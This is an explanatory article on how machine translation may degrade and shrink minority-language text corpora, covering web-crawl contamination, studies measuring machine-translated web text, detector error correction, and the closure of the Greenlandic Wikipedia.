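# Feedback loops between machine translation and shrinking minority-language corpora

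## How machine translation could shrink and spoil the text of small languages

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text by software, either a dedicated system or a general language model such as those behind chatbots. This software learns a language from published text. When a language has little text, this can create a feedback loop: poor machine translations are posted on the web, developers collect them as training data, and the next system learns their mistakes. People who can easily get a translation may also have less reason to write in the language themselves, which would make good text scarcer as bad text accumulates.

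The concern is mainly about minority languages, whose speakers live alongside a larger, more powerful language that most of them also use, as Basque speakers do with Spanish and French, and Irish speakers with English. Researchers need evidence from each language to tell whether this feedback loop has formed there, and the answer may well differ between two neighbouring languages.

### How a model learns a language from text

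A language model starts with no grammar or dictionary. Engineers take a corpus, a large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of $p$, its penalty is $-\log p$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is near 0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over billions of these predictions to lower the average penalty.

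This procedure does not distinguish good Basque from bad. If a wrong case ending appears often enough in the corpus, the model learns to predict it. Vanmassenhove (2025) points out in *Losing our Tail, Again* that next-word predictors tend to amplify whatever is already frequent. The many rare words, forms and constructions that together make up much of a language (its tail) add little to the average penalty, and many of them never occur in a small corpus.

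A translation system makes the same kind of guess, but it also uses a sentence in another language. It therefore needs parallel text, which is the same content in two languages, matched sentence by sentence. Human translators supply some of it, and "mining" programs find more by searching the web for sentences in different languages that seem to mean the same thing. When that runs out, developers turn to back-translation. They take native text, which a competent speaker composed in the language, have a machine translate it into English, and then train the system to translate the machine's English back into the original. The machine's clumsy English is only the input, so the system still learns to write from human text. Back-translation produces one kind of synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model. Other synthetic data enters a corpus by accident, and then the text the model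 learns to imitate may contain a machine's mistakes.

Current systems combine all of these. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages. One version is Llama 3, a general language model, trained further on web pages, Bibles, dictionaries and about 135 million back-translated sentences. Such systems can often interpret a sentence in a small language by using what they learned from other languages, yet fail to write a decent one. Meta's system achieves "non-trivial" results when translating from 1,600 languages, but into only about 1,200.

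### Where the text comes from

Most of it comes from web crawls. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, runs software that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Raw pages need processing before they can be used as a corpus. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) started with 7.2 petabytes of web archives. They extracted the running text from the page code, used a classifier to label each document's language, removed near-duplicates and scored the rest for quality. This produced about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages.

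The labelling step works less well for small languages because so few pages are written in them. If one page in a million is in a given language, and the classifier wrongly gives that label to one in ten thousand of the others, it collects about a hundred false pages for every true one. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), Google's account of gathering text in more than 1,500 languages, lists this imbalance among the main obstacles. Contamination is worst when a small language is closely related to a large one. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report that text in the larger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of the smaller one's supposed corpus. Speakers who checked samples of the Asturian text in HPLT 3.0 judged that between 19% and 31% was in another language, often Spanish. Sentences paired with translations are also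 so rare in small languages that even a low error rate leaves a crawled collection mostly noise, according to the *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021).

Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 160 languages. Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, describes a project to widen the crawl's coverage, in which 67 contributors had supplied more than 4,700 URLs of non-English pages.

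Wikipedia is the next major source, with editions in over 340 languages according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Developers generally regard it as high-quality text and, as Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, typically repeat it several times in the training mix. A mistake there can therefore affect a model more than the same mistake on an ordinary page.

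The Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make the translations trivial to match. But it covers a narrow range of subjects in an old and formal style, and Alastruey and colleagues warn that a model which writes that way will sound very unnatural. Government documents help where a language has official status. European Union law, for example, appears in Irish. Bibles and laws in small languages are usually the work of human translators, so even a clean corpus may hold much less native text than its size suggests.

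For most languages, the text available online comes mainly from Wikipedia and scripture. Penedo and colleagues sorted their corpus into 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. In Oepen and colleagues' corpus, biblical sites supply nearly all the documents in Bemba, which has millions of speakers in Zambia, and Wikipedia supplies 85% of those in Santali, which millions speak in India.

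### How much text there is

HPLT 3.0 gives a current measure of the gap. The last column shows the number of unique sentence pairs mined from the same web data.

| Language | Web text (tokens) | English tokens for each token | Sentence pairs with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 1 | – |
| Finnish | 73 billion | about 220 | 47.6 million |
| Catalan | 22 billion | about 730 | 17.6 million |
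| Basque | 3.2 billion | 5,000 | 2.6 million |
| Galician | 3.1 billion | about 5,200 | 3.5 million |

FineWeb2 draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and covers 1,868 language-script pairs. Only 203 of these pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have no more than 100. One person with a translation tool could publish more than 100 pages in an afternoon.

Researchers can deliberately produce even more machine-translated text. Oepen and colleagues also machine-translated English text into 36 languages and language variants as extra training material, producing about 3.3 trillion tokens. The average for each is some 90 billion tokens, nearly thirty times all the Basque in their web corpus. They publish the translations separately from the crawled text and call for closer study of the risks of training on them. Model builders can exclude a labelled collection like this more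 easily than they can avoid unlabelled machine text on the open web.

### Minority and low-resource are different things

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. Developers of translation systems often count a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million parallel "documents", most of which are single sentences. Alastruey and colleagues subdivide these languages into low-resource (40,000 to a million documents), extremely low-resource (1,000 to 40,000), and "zero-resource" (under 1,000). A Bible plus one other source provides roughly 40,000 documents.

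The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of the web is written in it. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, while Amharic has about 35 million and 0.0046%, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report on Common Crawl's official statistics. Companies can also neglect widely spoken languages. Vanmassenhove cites Bengali, which is the seventh most spoken language in the world but is not among the top fifty into which companies adapt their products.

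By contrast, few people use Irish as their everyday language, yet Oepen and colleagues extracted 3.9 million Irish–English sentence pairs from the web, against 1.5 million for Georgian, the main language of a country. Because these pairs are mined and uneven in quality, we can't tell from them which side of the million line Irish belongs on, but they do show that a minority language can have more parallel text than a state language.

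The two labels correspond to different dangers. Machine-translated text can easily outweigh human writing in a small corpus, in Gujarati as well as in Asturian. Bilingual speakers can stop writing in one of their languages and still write in the other, which puts Basque and Irish at risk however large their corpora grow.

### Five claims

The worry that machine translation could shrink and spoil the text of small languages combines at least five claims, though people usually present it as a single story. Any one of the claims could be false while the others are true.

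1. **Much of the text in the language is machine translated.** This is a question of counting, and the answer depends on what one counts: all web pages, one Wikipedia edition, or the part of a crawl that survives filtering.
2. **Training on that text makes models worse.** Worse than what? If the alternative is clean text, the claim is easy to believe. If the alternative is almost no text, a flawed translation might still teach a model something.
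3. **The damage builds up over generations of models.** A model that is somewhat worse because of bad data, and stays somewhat worse, is a disappointment but not a spiral. The claim requires each model's faults to make the next model's training text worse again. Researchers call the extreme result model collapse: a loss of quality or variety when models train, over generations, on the output of earlier ones.
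4. **Translation makes people write less in the language.** A fall in writing after translation tools arrive would not be enough, because schooling, migration and social media also change what people write.
5. **Less writing speeds language shift**, a community's move, over years or generations, from one language to another. Shift has strong causes of its own. Alastruey and colleagues describe a common pattern in which young people leave the countryside for work or study in the city and end up more at home in the official language than in their grandparents'. Many languages have also lasted for centuries with hardly any writing.

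A chain of plausible steps is much less certain than any one of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five claims has a 70% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that the first three are all true is then 34%, the chance that the last two are both true is 49%, and the chance that all five are true is 17%.

### Two loops

Claims 1 to 3 make up the data loop, which spoils the text of a language. Poor machine output enters the corpus and worsens the next model, which then produces more poor output. Claims 4 and 5 make up the incentive loop, which shrinks the amount of text. Translation lowers the reward for writing in the language, so people produce less native text, and the reward falls further as readers and writers become fewer.

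Machine translation can spoil a small language's text or reduce how much is written, and either effect can occur without the other. If advertising-funded sites post millions of machine-translated pages in a language, models trained on the web could get worse even though its speakers write as much as ever. In another case, a town council that used to draft its notices in the minority language might switch to the majority language and tell residents to use the translate button in their browsers. The council would then stop producing native text, but no machine text would enter any corpus, because the translations appear on screen and are not saved.

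The loops do meet in one quantity. Let $N$ be the native text that appears in a year and $M$ the machine-translated text. The machine share is

$$s = \frac{M}{N + M}$$

and it rises when $M$ grows or when $N$ falls. With ten million words of each, the share is 50%. If people then write half as much, it goes to 67% without a single extra word of machine output. A corpus builder who sees only the rising share cannot tell a flood of translations from a retreat of writers, and the remedies are different. Filters can take out $M$ but cannot put back $N$.

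Better translation would affect the loops differently. If machine text became as correct, varied and idiomatic as a competent speaker's, training on it would do no harm, so claim 2 would be false and the data loop would stop. The incentive loop would remain and might strengthen, because a perfect translate button would give the council an even better excuse. But it might weaken instead, because a novelist whose Basque book reaches English readers through good translation has more reason to write in Basque. Even the direction of the effect in claim 4 is therefore uncertain.

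The data loop is thus most dangerous for languages in which software can produce text that looks publishable but isn't. If no system can produce a language at all, there is no machine text to worry about, and if systems write it well, the text is harmless. Extending coverage to more languages with little training text risks adding to the group in between.

### Who has raised the worry

Builders of translation systems saw part of the problem early. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's earlier system for 200 languages, acknowledges that the web already contains machine translation and that the project's own mined data probably does too. *Lost in Translation* (2023), on the use of language models to analyse content in languages other than English, lists machine-translated web text among several sources of error in training data. Thompson and colleagues raise the practical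 concern that models trained on scraped text may produce less fluent output with more invented content, especially in small languages. All three address claims 1 and 2.

Two position papers argue for claim 3. Vanmassenhove is less concerned with whole languages disappearing than with losses within each one, as rare words and grammatical forms disappear from models' output and then from their training data. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that model collapse would do the most harm to communities with little data, because generated content overwhelms a small body of real text more easily. Communities that cannot afford to collect new text may also fall back on synthetic text, which would further contaminate their data. Both papers argue for taking the risk seriously but do not set out to measure it in particular languages.

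The version best known to the public is MIT Technology Review's "doom spiral", which includes the Greenlandic Wikipedia among its cases. It argues that bad articles lead to bad models, which lead to the decline of the languages. That last step depends on claims 4 and 5, and neither follows from bad articles or bad models.

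## Measuring how much web text in a language is machine translated

The main study of this question began when several people who worked on MT noticed that much of the internet in their native low-resource languages looked machine translated, one of the study's authors explained in Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*.

Few publishers say whether a person or software translated their pages, so Thompson and colleagues used the number of languages in which a sentence appears as an indirect sign of machine translation. Human translators charge for each additional language, while software can add one for almost nothing, so a sentence that appears in thirty languages is more likely to be machine translated than one that appears in two.

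### Counting the languages a sentence appears in

The team started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from Common Crawl. The mining software, LASER, converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences that mean the same thing in different languages get similar numbers, and the software pairs sentences whose numbers are close. Each pair has a score for how much closer its two sentences are to each other than to other candidates.

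Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into groups of mutual translations, starting with the highest-scoring pairs. If neither sentence in a pair was already in a group, the pair started a new one. If one sentence was, the other joined its group. For example, if "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" in one place and with Portuguese "olá" in another, the three form one group. After removing duplicates, the team had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups. A sentence's multi-way parallelism is the number of languages in its group.

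The next step was to grade the translations with CometQE, a model trained on human ratings that scores a translation without comparing it to a correct version. It scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions. Separately, professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average quality score | Length in English (characters) | English sentences on "conversation and opinion" |
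|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

Quality falls by 6.2 points from the smallest groups to the largest. It falls in all eight translation directions, and the shorter sentences in large groups do not explain the drop. The team concludes that machines produced most of the large groups. LASER scores, which measure how close a translation is to its original, also support this conclusion. They average 2.8 percentage points higher for machine translations than for human ones, and they tend to be higher in large groups.

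Highly parallel sentences are far more common in small languages. In the ten languages with the least text in ccMatrix, the average sentence and its translations span 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text.

### The 57% figure

The last three rows of the table add up to 57.1%, a figure that became famous but was misreported. Vice reported that over half of the sentences on the web had been translated into two or more languages. Digital Trends went further with the headline *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge*.

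The 57.1% is a share of the translation corpus. The corpus includes a sentence only if the mining software has found a translation of it, so untranslated pages are missing from the total. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the web has been translated.

The share of the whole web is much smaller, at least in large languages. Thompson and colleagues found a translation for 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the underlying crawls and 17.5% of the French ones. Sentences found in three or more languages therefore make up less than a tenth of the English total. That portion still includes originals and human translations, because the corpus does not record which sentence in a group came first.

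### From large languages to small ones

The conclusion that a large part of the text in small languages is machine translated is an inference that relies on three claims: a large part of that text has a translation somewhere, most of the translated sentences are highly parallel, and highly parallel sentences are mostly machine translated.

The evidence for the first step comes from large languages, because the team scored quality only for pairs drawn from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, where CometQE is most reliable. High parallelism may have another cause in a small language. A hotel with a two-language website will probably choose English and Spanish, and only a publisher with dozens of languages includes Xhosa. Small languages would therefore have high parallelism even if humans did all the translating. Human translations of the Bible are an example. The share of religious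 sentences in the English sample rises with parallelism, from 3.4% to 5.4%, but this increase is too small to account for the pattern in the study's 90 fairly common languages.

False matches could also lower the quality scores. Groups grow by chaining pairs together, so one false match adds a sentence that isn't a translation of the others. False matches are common in small languages. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 20 language pairs in WikiMatrix, which other researchers had mined from Wikipedia with LASER. On average, 68% of the sampled pairs were not translations of each other. Many had the same structure but different facts, such as the names of different prime ministers. Large groups have higher LASER scores, which suggests that false matches don't explain the whole drop in quality, but they could explain part of it.

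The third step is missing its most important numbers, the total amounts of text in the 36 smallest of the 90 languages. Without those totals, nobody can compute from this corpus what share of the sentences in those languages has a translation.

Other biases probably inflate the estimate. Many websites link each page to its translations, so a crawler that follows links may collect more translated text than a representative sample would contain. LASER's bias toward machine output may also cause ccMatrix to include too much of it.

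The data are also old, with crawls running from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots. Free online translation dates from 1997, so the crawls contain the output of many earlier systems, much of it poor by today's standards. A language that gained its first translation system after 2020 would appear free of machine translation in this corpus, though its web text might contain some now.

There is good evidence that publishers put out machine translations in bulk and that this affects smaller languages most. The study does not give a figure that a language office could quote for how much of the web text in its own language is machine translated.

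### Who publishes the text

Advertising seems to explain some of the machine translation. Thompson and colleagues took 100 highly parallel English sentences on "conversation and opinion" and searched for the pages they came from. Most came from articles that took little knowledge to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so it was probably the original. The team suspects that publishers produce cheap English articles for advertising income and translate them into many languages to earn more. This is a guess based on the pages' content, since the team did not identify or question the owners.

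Gambling is another commercial source. Oepen and colleagues list common phrases in the HPLT 3.0 corpus, and "jackpot party slots" occurs 435,000 times in the Khmer part. A Javanese phrase for World Cup betting occurs 17,000 times. Human copywriters may have written some of these pages, but the repetition shows how much promotional text can remain after filtering.

Other site owners may publish in a small language without deciding to. They install a translation plug-in, which generates versions of their pages in many languages, and crawlers collect the results. The makers of ParaCrawl, a collection of parallel text, told Thompson and colleagues that they can detect common plug-ins with simple rules. In low-resource languages that popular translation systems support, those rules remove most of the parallel text that ParaCrawl gathers. This is more direct evidence than the quality scores, because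 a plug-in leaves recognisable traces in the page whether its translation is good or bad. However, it comes from private correspondence and includes no figures.

Machine-translated social media posts can add to the total only if the platform gives each translation its own web address. A count of web text would also miss most machine-made phrase books in Indigenous languages, which anyone can sell through a print-on-demand service, because a crawl would collect the sales page but not the book.

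### Newer counts of AI text

The most recent broad measurement covers text that language models wrote or edited, rather than machine-translated text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 such text appeared on 17.0% of pages with no English and 32.8% of pages only in English. The share for pages with no English has risen by 4.8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

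Those estimates include a correction for the detector's frequent mistakes. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine text it flags, and its specificity is the share of human text it correctly leaves unflagged. In a test on non-English text, the team's main detector had a sensitivity of 36%. That figure is an average over a few languages, and Visokay and colleagues warn against applying it to any single language. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the tests covered.

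The count also leaves out most older machine translation. To measure false alarms, the team ran its detector on pages from before 2022 and assumed that humans had written nearly all of them. The correction for false alarms would therefore subtract any ordinary machine translation that the detector flagged. A stronger commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 older pages the team checked with it, yet some of those pages come from the same years as ccMatrix, when machine translations were already plentiful. Detectors of AI writing evidently miss ordinary machine translation. The 17.0% may include some recent translations by chatbots, but it does not update Thompson and colleagues' results and cannot be added to them.

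Estimates of AI text vary widely even in English. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* applied the same main detector to English pages from June 2026 and flagged 9% of them. One of Visokay and colleagues' tests suggests that this detector catches about 72% of AI text in English. If so, correcting for the misses would raise Pew's figure to 12.5% at most. Most of the gap between 9% and 32.8% must therefore come from other choices, such as which pages are sampled and what score counts as AI.

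### Asking speakers to read a sample

A corpus builder can also draw a random sample and ask speakers to read it. Kreutzer and colleagues did this for 205 language-specific corpora from five public datasets. Fifty-one volunteers judged up to 100 lines from each corpus, marking each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. For parallel text, they could also mark a line as a wrong translation.

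| Dataset | Kind of text | Correct lines, each language counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by size of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Parallel | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | Parallel | 24% | 51% |
| ParaCrawl | Parallel | 76% | 83% |
| mC4 | One language | 72% | 93% |
| OSCAR | One language | 87% | 99% |

The two columns of results differ because the corpora for large languages are cleaner and supply most of the lines. Someone who samples mC4 as a whole will find it nearly flawless and never see its smaller corpora. In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the lines were usable, and in 15 the volunteers found no usable lines.

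None of these numbers measures machine translation. Volunteers were told to be forgiving about translation mistakes and had no category for text in the right language that sounded unnatural, so a machine-translated sentence could easily count as correct. Kreutzer and colleagues list the share of machine-generated text among the things their audit leaves out.

When speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages, Oepen and colleagues asked them about unnatural text, a category that covered keyword lists, boilerplate and "very obvious machine translation". The estimated share was 0–5% in Galician and Yoruba, 2–8% in Asturian and 24–30% in Czech. The low figures for three of the smaller languages are encouraging, but the corpus had already been filtered, and fluent machine translation would not have counted as unnatural. The Czech estimate depends heavily on the annotator, since one marked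 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

Readers disagree so much that an audit has to test them too. A language office could mix in passages it knows to be native text, human translation and machine translation, without telling the readers which is which. Their answers would show how often they miss machine text and how often they mistake human writing for it. Each passage also needs at least two readers. Non-speakers can help with the first pass. In Kreutzer and colleagues' audit of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. Recognising a stilted but grammatical sentence is much harder and needs a good speaker.

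### Text in the wrong language

Small-language corpora often contain text in a larger related language, so an audit should check the language before looking for machine translation. In HPLT 3.0, software that checked each segment classified 2% of the Sicilian corpus as Sicilian and 76% as Italian. It classified only 4% of the Lombard corpus as Lombard.

Some of these errors come from gaps in the software's list of languages. Oepen and colleagues' classifier had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, so it labelled most such pages Bosnian. Speakers later judged that about 70% of the Bosnian sample was in another language. Software can also confuse languages from distant regions. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

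A machine-translation detector run on such a corpus would mostly be measuring Italian or Serbian. Better language identification helps, but it also removes genuine text. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger classifier to the worst parts of CCAligned, the usable share of the Lingala text rose from 8% to 80%, but the corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and lost half of its genuine Lingala.

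### Automatic detectors

Speakers cannot read millions of pages, so larger surveys need software. The simplest approach is to ask a chatbot whether a human or a machine translated a passage. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on Swahili and Afrikaans, among other languages. Without examples, the models correctly identified 73–83% of the human translations but only 14–46% of the machine ones, because they tended to label fluent text as human. Giving them six labelled examples did not reliably help. All three models date from 2025. Newer ones may detect more, but text from newer translation systems may also be harder to detect.

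Classifiers trained for the task do better, especially on longer passages. The team trained two on 3,000 sentences in each language, Afrikaans and Swahili, and scored them on the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gets 50%. The classifiers scored 64–67% on single sentences from the same collection. On passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences, they scored 87–97% in Afrikaans and 73–75% in Swahili. An audit should therefore sample paragraphs or whole pages.

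These results come from translation systems whose output was in the classifiers' training data, but nobody can list all the systems whose output appears in a real web corpus. Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023) reported earlier, in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, that a classifier trained on translations from German still worked on other source languages and translation systems. But in Yemanberhan and colleagues' English and Spanish tests, sensitivity dropped by 6 to 12 percentage points on systems absent from the training data. They did not run that test in Swahili or Afrikaans.

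False alarms are the bigger worry. A rough calculation from the published averages for English and Spanish puts specificity on longer passages between 64% and 82%. This means the classifiers mislabeled roughly 18% to 36% of the human translations as machine translated, even in two of the languages with the most text available. All the human-written text in these tests was translated, so the false alarm rate may be different for text originally written in the language.

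Detection also gets harder as translation improves. One classifier detected 88% of the poorest translations and 55% of the best. This is partly reassuring for training data, since the text that goes undetected is the least likely to do harm. But it makes trends hard to interpret. If a detector flags less of a language's web text each year, publishers may be posting fewer machine translations, or the translations may have improved.

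Other methods depend less on examples of each translation system. One is to translate a suspect passage into another language and back again, because machine text tends to change less than human text in the process. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, reached 75.0% accuracy this way in a test involving French, against 62.8% for the best earlier method. The method requires decent translation in both directions, since a bad system would change human and machine text alike, and many small languages lack this.

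Another option is to look for translationese, the statistical traits that distinguish translated from native text, such as a narrower vocabulary or sentence structures carried over from the source. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained only on human writing and human translations, so that it could not learn the quirks of a particular machine. Such a classifier can help a corpus builder estimate how much of a corpus is native text, but it is unsuitable for measuring machine translation in Irish because it would probably also flag human translations of European law.

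Watermarks would avoid this guesswork for some text. The developer of a translation system uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in two before the system picks each word, and makes the system slightly favour one half. A person writing without the key would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage, give or take 14. A passage with 130 almost certainly came from the watermarked system. The method detects only the output of developers who take part, and rewriting a passage weakens the signal. It also can't identify translations already on the web that were produced without a watermark.

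### Turning flags into an estimate

Since every detector makes mistakes in both directions, the share of text that it flags is not the share that is machine translated. The correction is short. Let $p$ be the true machine share, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flagged share $f$ combines the machine text that the detector catches with the human text that it wrongly accuses:

$$f = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

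Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Visokay and colleagues build their estimates on the same relation, with extra terms for different kinds of page.

Suppose a detector with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags half of a sample. The estimated share of machine-translated text is $(0.50 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.85 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.30/0.65$, or about 46%. In a sample of 1,000 passages, that means 462 machine translations, of which the detector catches 392, and 538 human texts, of which it wrongly flags 108. More than a fifth of the 500 flagged passages are human, so relying on individual flags can be unfair to writers even when the estimate works for the corpus as a whole.

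If the detector's makers measured those rates in a large language, it could easily be worse at recognising human writing in a small one, because it has seen few examples of dialect spelling, learners' writing or official prose in the small language. The table keeps the flagged share at 50% and sensitivity at 85%.

| Specificity in the small language | Estimated machine share |
|---|---|
| 95% | 56% |
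| 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 50% | 0% |

The same share of flagged text could come from a corpus that is more than half machine translated or from one written entirely by people. The specificities implied by Yemanberhan and colleagues' tests give estimates across the middle of this range. Lower sensitivity raises the estimate instead. If the detector catches only 60% of machine-translated text and specificity stays at 80%, the estimate rises from 46% to 75%.

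A larger sample would remove only part of the uncertainty in the 46% estimate. With 400 passages, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, and checking more passages reduces that. But if the 80% specificity comes from a trial on 100 human texts, the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 88%, which by itself allows estimates from 39% to 52%. Running the detector on a million more web pages would not narrow that range, so it would be more useful to test it on a larger set of texts that are certainly human, with the same mix of subjects, dialects and translated documents as the corpus.

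Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before AI writing was common, and a language office can test a machine-translation detector in a similar way. If no public translation system supported the language before a certain year, pages saved before then must be almost entirely human-written, and any that the detector flags can be counted as errors. The method suits languages that gained machine translation recently. For Irish or Basque, the cut-off year is much earlier, and the older web may be too small, or too different in its subjects, to represent what people write now.

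## Auditing a small-language Wikipedia

A Wikipedia edition is easier to audit than a web crawl because every page has a history showing which account added each piece of text and when. An auditor can therefore check who wrote an article as well as how it reads. Checking each page also matters more, because in many small languages Wikipedia supplies much of the text that developers can easily collect.

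### How much of the training text is Wikipedia

MIT Technology Review reported an estimate that in 2020 Wikipedia made up more than half of the training data for models translating some African languages with millions of speakers, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. It also reported that in 2022 a German team found Wikipedia to be the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

The second figure evidently comes from *Crawling Under-Resourced Languages* (Körner, Helfer and colleagues, 2022). The group runs a portal in Leipzig where anyone can submit the addresses of web pages in a small language. Software crawls those sites for up to six hours and keeps the text in that language. Between 2016 and 2022, the portal received 202 submissions covering 134 languages. For 27 of these languages, all the text came from Wikipedia.

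That count covers only what users sent to one portal, and other results from the portal suggest that the web often has more text in those languages. After language experts contacted the team about Rundi, which is spoken in Burundi, the corpus grew from about 3,000 sentences to 17,361. Where contributors supplied a good range of sites, Wikipedia accounted for only 12.7% of the sentences in Tswana, 8.0% in Xhosa and 2.9% in Bengali. Many of the useful pages had addresses ending in .de, .pl or another code for a country where nobody speaks the language natively, so the address would give a crawler little indication of the page's language.

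The 2020 figure is harder to establish because it depends on which system and which kind of text one counts. At the time, parallel text for African languages came mostly from religious publishers, so a system trained only on parallel text probably didn't get most of it from Wikipedia. Wikipedia could more plausibly have supplied most of the text in a single language, but in May 2020 the Igbo edition had fewer than 1,500 articles for 27 million speakers, and Luo and Fon had no edition. The figure may be right for particular systems, but it is too uncertain to quote for African languages in general. For small languages in general, Penedo and colleagues' count of documents from Wikipedia and Bible-related sites is safer to cite.

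Wikipedia also affects models indirectly. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have used it to train the software that sorts Common Crawl by language, and as the standard of good writing when they filter other pages. If the Greenlandic edition is badly written, such software could learn to accept similar text and reject well-written pages. Researchers also build tests from Wikipedia text, and a test built from faulty articles could give a model higher scores for reproducing their faults.

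### The Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers. Its Wikipedia opened in 2003. According to MIT Technology Review, Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, took over managing the site in about 2021. It then had about 1,500 articles, nearly all written by people who did not speak Greenlandic. Wehr guessed that only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed.

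A growing number of the articles looked as if they had been pasted from translation software. Some contained random strings of letters, and one gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted almost everything.

According to the decision to close the edition, reproduced in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the machine text came at first from experimental Greenlandic translators and more recently from "AI tools like Google Translate." Google Translate added Greenlandic only in June 2024, so it cannot have produced the articles that Wehr deleted three years earlier. Machine text kept arriving after that purge, and Wehr, the only active administrator, had to find and remove it.

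On 12 September 2025, the Language Committee, a group of volunteers that decides which Wikipedia editions open and close, accepted the proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. A committee member explained that the edition had never developed a viable community, had barely grown in five years, and consisted mostly of short or unintelligible articles. The member added that machine-generated nonsense could misrepresent the language and that people in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude to the project. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, a site where volunteers prepare new editions.

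The committee counted one or two Greenlandic contributors over two decades, and for most of that time no one could easily machine-translate text into Greenlandic. Translation software therefore can't explain the shortage of writers, and without it the edition would probably have been nearly empty. The case is good evidence that machine translation can fill a small corpus with nonsense, but it does little to show that machine translation makes speakers stop writing.

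Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes Danish as the language of advancement in Greenland: many students go to Denmark for university, where Danish and English dominate, and public authorities often write legal documents in Danish. These conditions could help explain why so few Greenlanders took part in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, though nobody has shown that they discouraged anyone from writing for it. Eurac Research takes its account of the Wikipedia from MIT Technology Review, so it does not independently confirm the magazine's reporting.

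Closing the edition stops new articles from appearing there. Corpora that copied the old ones still contain them.

### Reports from other editions

MIT Technology Review gave figures for several other editions in September 2025, and they differ a good deal in strength.

For Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, the magazine's own audit estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences had portions produced by machine translation. This estimate excludes very short pages and counts pages that are only partly machine translated, so the machine-translated share of the words could be much lower than two-thirds.

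Volunteers who work on the Wikipedia editions in four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Their estimates are valuable because they can read the articles and know their editions well. But the estimates may be too high, because editors who often repair bad articles see a larger share of them than a random sample would contain.

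Noah Haʻalilio Solomon, who teaches Hawaiian at the University of Hawaiʻi, estimated that about 35% of the words on some Hawaiian Wikipedia pages were incomprehensible. His estimate applies only to those pages, and some of the incomprehensible words could have come from a bad human writer rather than machine translation.

Together these reports make it likely that several small editions contain a great deal of machine translation. Each report measures something different, so they can't be used to rank the editions or calculate an average for small languages. The magazine also described a healthy edition, the Inari Saami Wikipedia, which speakers maintain. Inari Saami is a language of northern Finland with only a few hundred speakers.

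### Machine translation, bots and people who don't know the language

Machine translation gets the blame for a lot of text that it did not produce.

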